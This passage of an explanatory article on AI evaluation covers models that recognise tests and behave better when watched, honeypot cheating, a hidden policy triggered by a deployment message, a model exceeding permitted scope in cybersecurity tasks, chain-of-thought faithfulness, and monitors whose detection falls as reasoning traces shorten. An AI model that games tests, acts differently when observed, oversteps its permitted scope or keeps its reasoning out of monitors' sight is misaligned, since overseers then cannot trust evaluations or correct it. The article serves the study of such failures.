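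When Santos-Grueiro reworded the opening messages, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, a drop of 84 percentage points. This mostly reflects a loss of the required format, since about four fifths of the wrong results contained no valid label, but the paper treats the drop as a measure of uncertainty about which policy is active. More worrying for a tester, the model printed "COMPLY" in only one case, so someone who tried these variations without knowing the exact deployment message would hardly have seen the second policy.

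### How much the signs can matter

The paper also gives a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in deployment can differ. Let $I$ be the mutual information between what the system can observe and whether it is in a test. It measures, in natural logarithm units, how much the observations reveal. If tests and real use are equally common, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most

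$$\sqrt{2I}$$

Suppose the best possible guesser could tell a test from real use 55% of the time, with equal error rates for both. The mutual information is then about 0.005, so failure rates in tests and in real use can differ by at most 10 percentage points. At 75%, the limit is about 51 points. Making tests harder to recognise is therefore worthwhile even if some signs remain. However, an evaluator can't easily use the formula to certify a system, because a failed attempt to distinguish tests from real use doesn't prove that the system can't.

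Harder or more varied tests don't necessarily remove the signs that distinguish a test from deployment. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists possible signs, including prompt structure, available tools, formatting, and whether the system keeps information from earlier interactions. Weak signs can also add up over a long task. The paper tries to reduce a model's use of these signs through training that makes the difference between test and deployment harder to read from the model's internal activations. This training suppressed failures in three artificial settings without measurable loss on the tasks. In some cases the failures disappeared although the difference was still readable, and stronger training sometimes brought them back temporarily. The method makes policies that depend on these signs harder to maintain, but it can't guarantee that a model has no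 such policy.

A model can also change after the test. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* describes language models that pass standard tests of privacy, resistance to hostile prompts and honesty, yet become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking update. So two models could give the same outputs, even on prompts nobody tested, and still behave very differently after the same further training. The developer would have to test again after each update, even if the first test contained no sign that it was a test.

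### Evidence that models notice tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test, or behaviour that depends on signs of a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Later reports suggest that it has become common. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models. It also reported that Claude Opus 4.8 showed some signs of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about how a grader would mark its output, but with only modest effects on its behaviour.

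Chinese models show the same pattern. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the finding came from the research lab Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

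Awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. In a November 2026 study described by Infobae, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI tested whether six models respected warnings. They compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the model's reasoning mentioned a test | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |
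| Success in respecting warnings | 10.2–37.4 points lower than in real use | |

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it treated the warning as an attack. The researchers didn't assign these guesses at random, so the prompts that misled the models may also have been harder. They also warn that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. The test still seems somewhat useful for comparing models, because OpenAI reports that models that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use.

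Counting how often a model mentions being tested may miss awareness that the model doesn't express. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used a *probe*, a simple calculation on a model's internal activations, to separate benchmark questions from messages by real users. Given one random example of each, the probe at each model's best layer picked out the benchmark question more than 70% of the time. But a judge model detected no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs.

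The result doesn't prove that the models recognised the test without mentioning it, because benchmark questions differ from ordinary messages in style and subject, and a probe can pick up those differences. The probe's scores also barely predicted which individual outputs would mention a test. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "evaluation" side, the outputs of the models they tried showed signs of awareness more often, so the probe captured something that can affect behaviour. Neither a model's silence about the test nor a successful probe is therefore enough for an evaluator to determine whether the model recognised it.

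These uncertainties already affect decisions about releases. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because so many of the model's outputs mentioned that it was being tested that the results were unreliable.

### Doing right for relevant reasons

The non-identifiability argument is about where a system is safe, whereas the related distinction between moral performance and moral competence is about why it gives the right answer. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities set out this distinction in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026). Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026).

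The paper's co-authors, who include the philosopher Joshua May, argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence for reliable performance at scale. A model that has memorised the right answer to a well-known dilemma may fail on an unfamiliar one. Success in cases no evaluator thought to include is more likely if a model responds to the considerations that make an answer right. They also think that showing how and why a model responds would help the public decide whether to trust it, for example in allocating organs for transplant.

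Testing for competence is hard because models have probably seen the standard questions, and published discussions of the answers, during training. One proposal is to write new questions that a model can't pass by guessing what the evaluator wants to hear. Answers can also change with the format. In one study, models gave different and even opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to short open answers. Tests should therefore repeat each scenario with different wordings and formats.

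Another obstacle is that the same act can be right in one context and wrong in another. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day on which the lie is told makes no difference. The paper proposes varying both morally relevant and irrelevant details of a scenario to see whether the model responds only to the relevant ones. Moral standards also differ between cultures and fields of work. The paper takes the view that a clever test can't solve this, and suggests a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

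In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and argued that the field puts too much weight on whether a model's verdicts match an accepted answer. Two people can reach the same verdict even if one weighed the relevant facts and the other guessed.

Experiments in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) suggest that this choice of test can change the conclusion. On standard ethical scenarios, which present the relevant facts clearly, language models generally did better than people without special training. Kilov and colleagues then wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several of the models did worse than people without special training. The models were older than those in current use, so their scores may be out of date. But the reversal shows that a test can overestimate a model's moral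 skill when part of the task, in this case identifying the relevant facts, is already done.

An advocate of judging by results could accept all of this and ask for better scenarios. Much of the disagreement then disappears, because a tester can partly measure a system's sensitivity to relevant considerations through outcomes. To do so, the tester has to compare what the system does when those considerations change, which a single score can't show.

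### Changing one consideration at a time

Suppose the shop allows refunds within 30 days and wants to know whether customers' tone affects its agent's decisions. A tester takes 200 customer messages and writes four versions of each, in which the order is 20 or 40 days old and the customer is polite or angry. The agent handles each version once, in a fresh run, and the tester counts the denials.

| | Polite | Angry |
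|---|---|---|
| Order 20 days old (should pay) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| Order 40 days old (should deny) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 192 of 200 (96%) |

The age of the order should have a large effect, and it raises the denial rate by 88 percentage points for polite customers. Anger raises the rate by 12 points for orders that qualify for a refund, even though tone shouldn't matter.

The tester estimates the uncertainty by comparing the polite and angry versions of the same message. Suppose the agent denied 25 eligible requests only when the message was angry, one only when it was polite, and three in both versions. The 95% interval for the effect of anger is about 7 to 17 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

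A tester could easily miss this in an overall score. If 5% of customers with eligible orders write angrily, the agent wrongly denies 2.6% of eligible requests. Another agent might have the same failure rate regardless of the customer's tone. Only the first needs its treatment of angry customers corrected, and its failure rate will rise if a late delivery makes many customers angry at once. The tester can find this difference without reading any reasoning traces.

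The same method can test for evaluation awareness by varying whether the model sees a sign that it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a *honeypot*, a test environment with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and one environment isn't enough to show how general the effect is.

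A small effect from the added line is also ambiguous, because the model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have already recognised the test. The post also reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a trap, so a low cheating rate in recognisable traps may not carry over to other work.

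Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study by researchers at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar in India. They gave ten models everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy, and varied the apparent level of oversight. Averaged over 32 values, the models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The effect also varied with the combination of model and value. However, the researchers worded the rules differently for each value, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

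The refund test could have the same weakness. Angry messages may be longer, contain more spelling mistakes or leave out the order number, and any of these might cause the denials. The tester could write a polite message of the same length with the same mistakes, but can't control for every difference.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss failures that depend on a combination of features. Suppose an agent denies eligible refunds only when a message is both angry and in poor English. A tester who starts from polite messages in good English and changes either feature alone will miss the problem. Testing every combination quickly multiplies the number of messages. Ten features with two settings each give 1,024 versions of every message, compared with 11 when the tester changes one feature at a time.

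Detecting rare failures takes many more runs. If anger raised the denial rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the tester would need roughly 20,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Directed sampling could sometimes reduce that number.

Even a clear effect doesn't fully reveal an agent's reasons. One agent might deny angry customers because it treats anger as a sign of fraud, and another because it penalises rudeness. Both could produce the table above. The tester could add a version in which the angry customer provides proof of purchase, which should reduce the first agent's denials more than the second's. But if the first agent dismisses the proof as a possible forgery, the two will still behave alike.

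## What written reasoning adds

Two agents that deny the same angry customers for different reasons may write different things before they decide. One agent's reasoning trace might raise the possibility of fraud, while the other's comments on the customer's manners. How much an evaluator can learn from this depends on three properties of the trace:

- *Causal role*: the text affected the answer. A tester can check this by cutting the trace short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes.
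- *Faithfulness*: the text mentions the considerations that affected the answer.
- *Predictive value*: someone who has read the text can better predict what the system will do in other cases.

A trace can help predict behavior without being faithful. Suppose the shop's agent denies a refund because the customer's message is angry, but the trace always gives missing paperwork as the reason. That reason is wrong, but a tester who has noticed the pattern can predict that the agent will still deny the refund after the customer sends the paperwork.

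Many researchers have treated a trace as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. METR suggests thinking of the trace as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan, and that can be informative even if it leaves things out.

### Inserting a hint

Testers usually measure faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced its answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

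In 2025, Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted them.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, but that doesn't show it became more faithful. Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the judge alone can change the score. The table compares two ways of judging the same 10,276 traces. One searches for telltale phrases and sends the unmatched traces to three judge models. The other asks Claude Sonnet 4 whether the answer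 depended on the hint.

| Hint | Switches | Phrase search and three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question contains the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
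| All five | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The large gap for the professor hint comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. A trace might include the professor's view and a statement that the model will work the problem out independently, then end with the professor's answer. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the answer relied on the hint may not. The choice of judge also changes the ranking of the models, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other.

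Some switches may have nothing to do with the hint, because a model can change its answer by chance and Young ran each question only once without a hint. A sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If chance also produced 186 of the 650 switches in the second row, and Claude found no acknowledgement in any of them, leaving them out would raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

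Repeated runs with and without the hint help correct for chance. Suppose a model picks option B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 60 of 100 with it. The hint must account for at least 40 of the 60. If a monitor, usually another language model, reads the 60 traces and attributes 30 of the answers to the hint, the score used in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) is 30/40, or 75%. This is the most favourable interpretation, because up to 20 of the 30 flagged runs might have ended in B anyway, in which case the monitor caught only 10 of the 40, or 25%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on this share.

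The test also works only if the model follows bad hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that models lose this weakness as they improve, which leaves testers few changed answers to study. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning.

### Monitorability

A developer may care less about whether the trace is complete than about whether a monitor can detect misconduct from it, a property called *monitorability*. In 2025, METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always gave an automated monitor enough information to tell that the model was using the clue.

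This helps explain why the hint tests can give more pessimistic results. A model can follow "the answer is B" without writing anything about it, but it has more difficulty carrying out a complicated plan without working through it in the trace. Low faithfulness on simple hints therefore doesn't imply that a model would leave complicated misconduct out of its trace.

However, this argument gets weaker as models learn to do more without written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that the monitorability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", the previous model. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its trace. OpenAI added that the findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall to violate safety restrictions.

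The first qualification is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a decline in tests without such instructions. In these tests, a monitor answers a question about a run, such as whether a hint changed the answer, which method the model used, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The monitor sees only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra generally scored lower when the monitor saw only the trace or everything, and higher when it saw only the actions and outputs.

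OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. The gap remained in tests of destructive actions and of health questions that included a patient's opinion. In these tests, the change OpenAI introduced shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in the trace looked independent of that change, much as with the professor hint.

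Comparing traces of equal length helps to find the cause, but a company using the model has to monitor the traces the model actually writes. Astra scored lower than its predecessor on almost every test at the medium reasoning setting, where its traces were much shorter. Astra can also do many more tasks without written reasoning, so METR's condition that the model needs to write its reasoning down holds for fewer tasks.

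Some of the differences came from the scoring. In one test, most of the misses that OpenAI reviewed were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, for example over which file operations needed the user's confirmation.

### Do explanations help predict behaviour?

Mayne and colleagues measured predictive value directly. A model receives a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, then reads about a patient who differs in one or two features and guesses what the first model will answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

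$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations of 18 models achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in predicting the models' answers. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as explanations written for the user. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because a model's answers vary between runs. For Qwen3-32B, explanations achieved 35.6%, but even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have achieved only 77.8%.

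The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These replacements were nearly as useful for prediction, scoring 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from a different model, which had no access to the original model's reasons, provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of the predictive value in this experiment doesn't show that the explanations were faithful.

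The explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes cases. To study moral explanations in more detail, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave six well-known dilemmas to 13 models in three prompt styles and collected over 600 responses. Judge models sorted the responses into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% of human adults.

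The models' reasoning and choices were strongly associated overall, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models combined reasoning from the top stages with choices that seemed to fit stages 3 and 4, a mismatch that Kasat and colleagues call *moral decoupling*. It was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained for reasoning. The researchers suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the substance.

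The data don't fully support this interpretation. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than actions. In one dilemma, for example, people can use reasoning from any stage to defend either stealing a drug for a dying wife or not stealing it. The mismatch between explanations and choices therefore depends on how the study assigned stages to the choices. No humans checked the judges' labels, and the researchers describe their inference as correlational. The study also compared each explanation with the choice in the same response, so it doesn't show whether the explanation would predict the next choice. Kasat and colleagues propose a better test, using dilemmas where the more impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the right action.

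### Counting reasons across runs

An evaluator can treat stated reasons as data without assuming they are faithful. The evaluator classifies the reason in each run by a fixed rule, compares the reasons with the outcomes, and checks whether the reasons predict what happens when conditions change.

Suppose the shop wants its agent to check a customer's identity before paying a refund. The shop sends the agent the same message 100 times, and the agent checks the customer's identity in 95 runs. A judge model records the main reason in each trace.

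| Main reason in the trace | Safe (checked) | Unsafe (skipped) |
|---|---|---|
| The refund could go to a thief | 57 | 0 |
| This looks like a test | 30 | 0 |
| The customer is in a hurry | 2 | 4 |
| No clear reason | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 95 | 5 |

The shop would forecast a 5% failure rate from the outcomes alone. But the agent's written reasons cite a test in 30 of the runs. What the agent will do when nothing looks like a test depends on what it would have done in those runs if it hadn't seen signs of one.

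| Assumption about the 30 runs | Forecast failure rate without signs of a test |
|---|---|
| The reason was decorative, and the agent would have checked anyway | 5% |
| The agent would have behaved as in the other 70 runs | 7.1% |
| The agent would have skipped the check every time | 35% |

The usual 95% interval for five failures in 100 runs is about 1.6% to 11.3%. It doesn't include 35% because it covers only chance variation under the same conditions.

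The table can't show which assumption is right, but the shop can use it to decide what to test next. If the message came from an address containing "sandbox", for example, the shop could replace the address and run the message another 100 times. About 35 failures would mean that the test-related reasons had been a real warning, while about five would suggest that they had no bearing on the system's behavior. If the failure rate were still 5%, the chance of 12 or more failures would be below 1%. Distinguishing 5% from 7.1% would take about 2,000 runs of each version.

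One message can't show that the reason predicts anything, because replacing the address might have raised the failure rate whatever the traces contained. The shop should repeat the comparison with many messages and see whether failures rise most on those whose traces often cited a test. If they rise equally on all messages, the stated reasons add nothing to the forecast. Comparing messages also makes sense because, according to work cited by Heidari and colleagues, the prompt largely determines how likely a model is to mention a test, before it writes any reasoning.

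A reason can predict behaviour without causing it. An odd address might make the agent both mention a test and behave carefully, in which case the mention is still a useful warning. Training the agent to stop mentioning tests would then remove the warning without changing the behaviour.

Experiments on real models give mixed results on whether such reasons affect behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite one study in which mentioning a test in the reasoning had little causal effect on open models' benchmark behaviour, and another in which it increased refusals by Kimi K2.5. OpenAI reports that AISI found a clearer case of a consideration that didn't control behaviour. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra considered the permitted scope in every trace from one subset of runs but often exceeded it anyway.

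OpenAI's comparison used a simple version of this method. OpenAI simulated 54,218 programming tasks with both models and counted cases of serious misconduct. Astra had 34 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73, a reduction of 53%. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57%. Stated awareness of testing therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though this check can't rule out an effect from unstated awareness.

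Errors in classifying the reasons can change the forecast too. If 15 of the 30 traces in the shop's table only mention a test and then decide on other grounds, the highest forecast falls from 35% to 20%. The judge's instructions should distinguish mentioning a test from relying on it, and people should check a random sample of both the safe and the unsafe runs. The correction for judging errors described earlier can then adjust the counts. Even a careful reader can't establish from the text that a stated reason caused the decision. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its own judge, which assesses whether a model acted on its beliefs about oversight.

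### Striking transcripts

Mayne and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

GPT-5.2's explanations helped on average, and only 7.7% of them, including this one, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The researchers recorded only one answer to each version, so run-to-run variation could account for part of the contradiction. Repeating both versions would show how often the contradiction occurs.

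The more reasoning traces an evaluator has, the easier it is to find a striking one. If one trace in a thousand contains an alarming sentence, a test with 10,000 runs will yield about ten to choose from. A developer can just as easily pick a trace in which the model reasons admirably. A report that quotes a trace should therefore state how many traces the evaluator searched, how many fit the same description, and how the evaluator chose the one quoted. It should also include some traces drawn at random.

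Rare transcripts are still valuable. A single transcript that describes a plan to steal customer data is a good reason to investigate, even though it can't show how common such plans are.

### When the evaluator can't read the trace

Some developers hide the trace or show only a summary, which can deprive readers of information that the final answer omits. In Young's rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but an answer that only names the chosen option cannot also acknowledge a hint.

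If the shop could read only the agent's final replies, and the same proportion held, it would find about 10 mentions of a test instead of 30. Its highest forecast would drop from 35% to 15% even though the agent hadn't changed. A summary can cause the same problem if its writer, usually another model, leaves out remarks about testing as irrelevant.

Limited access to reasoning traces has already affected comparisons between models. Apollo Research could read Astra's traces but not those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. At the same reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that, given these rates and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw provided little evidence about Astra's alignment. A developer that won't release its traces could classify the reasons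 itself and publish the counts, but an outsider would still need to check a sample.

Future systems may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra alarmed several safety experts. These networks pass their internal activations through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation between written tokens. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about a precedent that could lead to models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

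Evaluators with access to a model's internal activations can also probe or push them, as Heidari and colleagues did, to look for considerations that the trace omits. However, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that pushing a model towards "this is a test" might make it behave more safely either because it then recognises a test or because the push directly affects refusal. The researchers found neurons involved in both test recognition and refusal, so a change in behaviour after such a push doesn't prove that recognising the test caused it.
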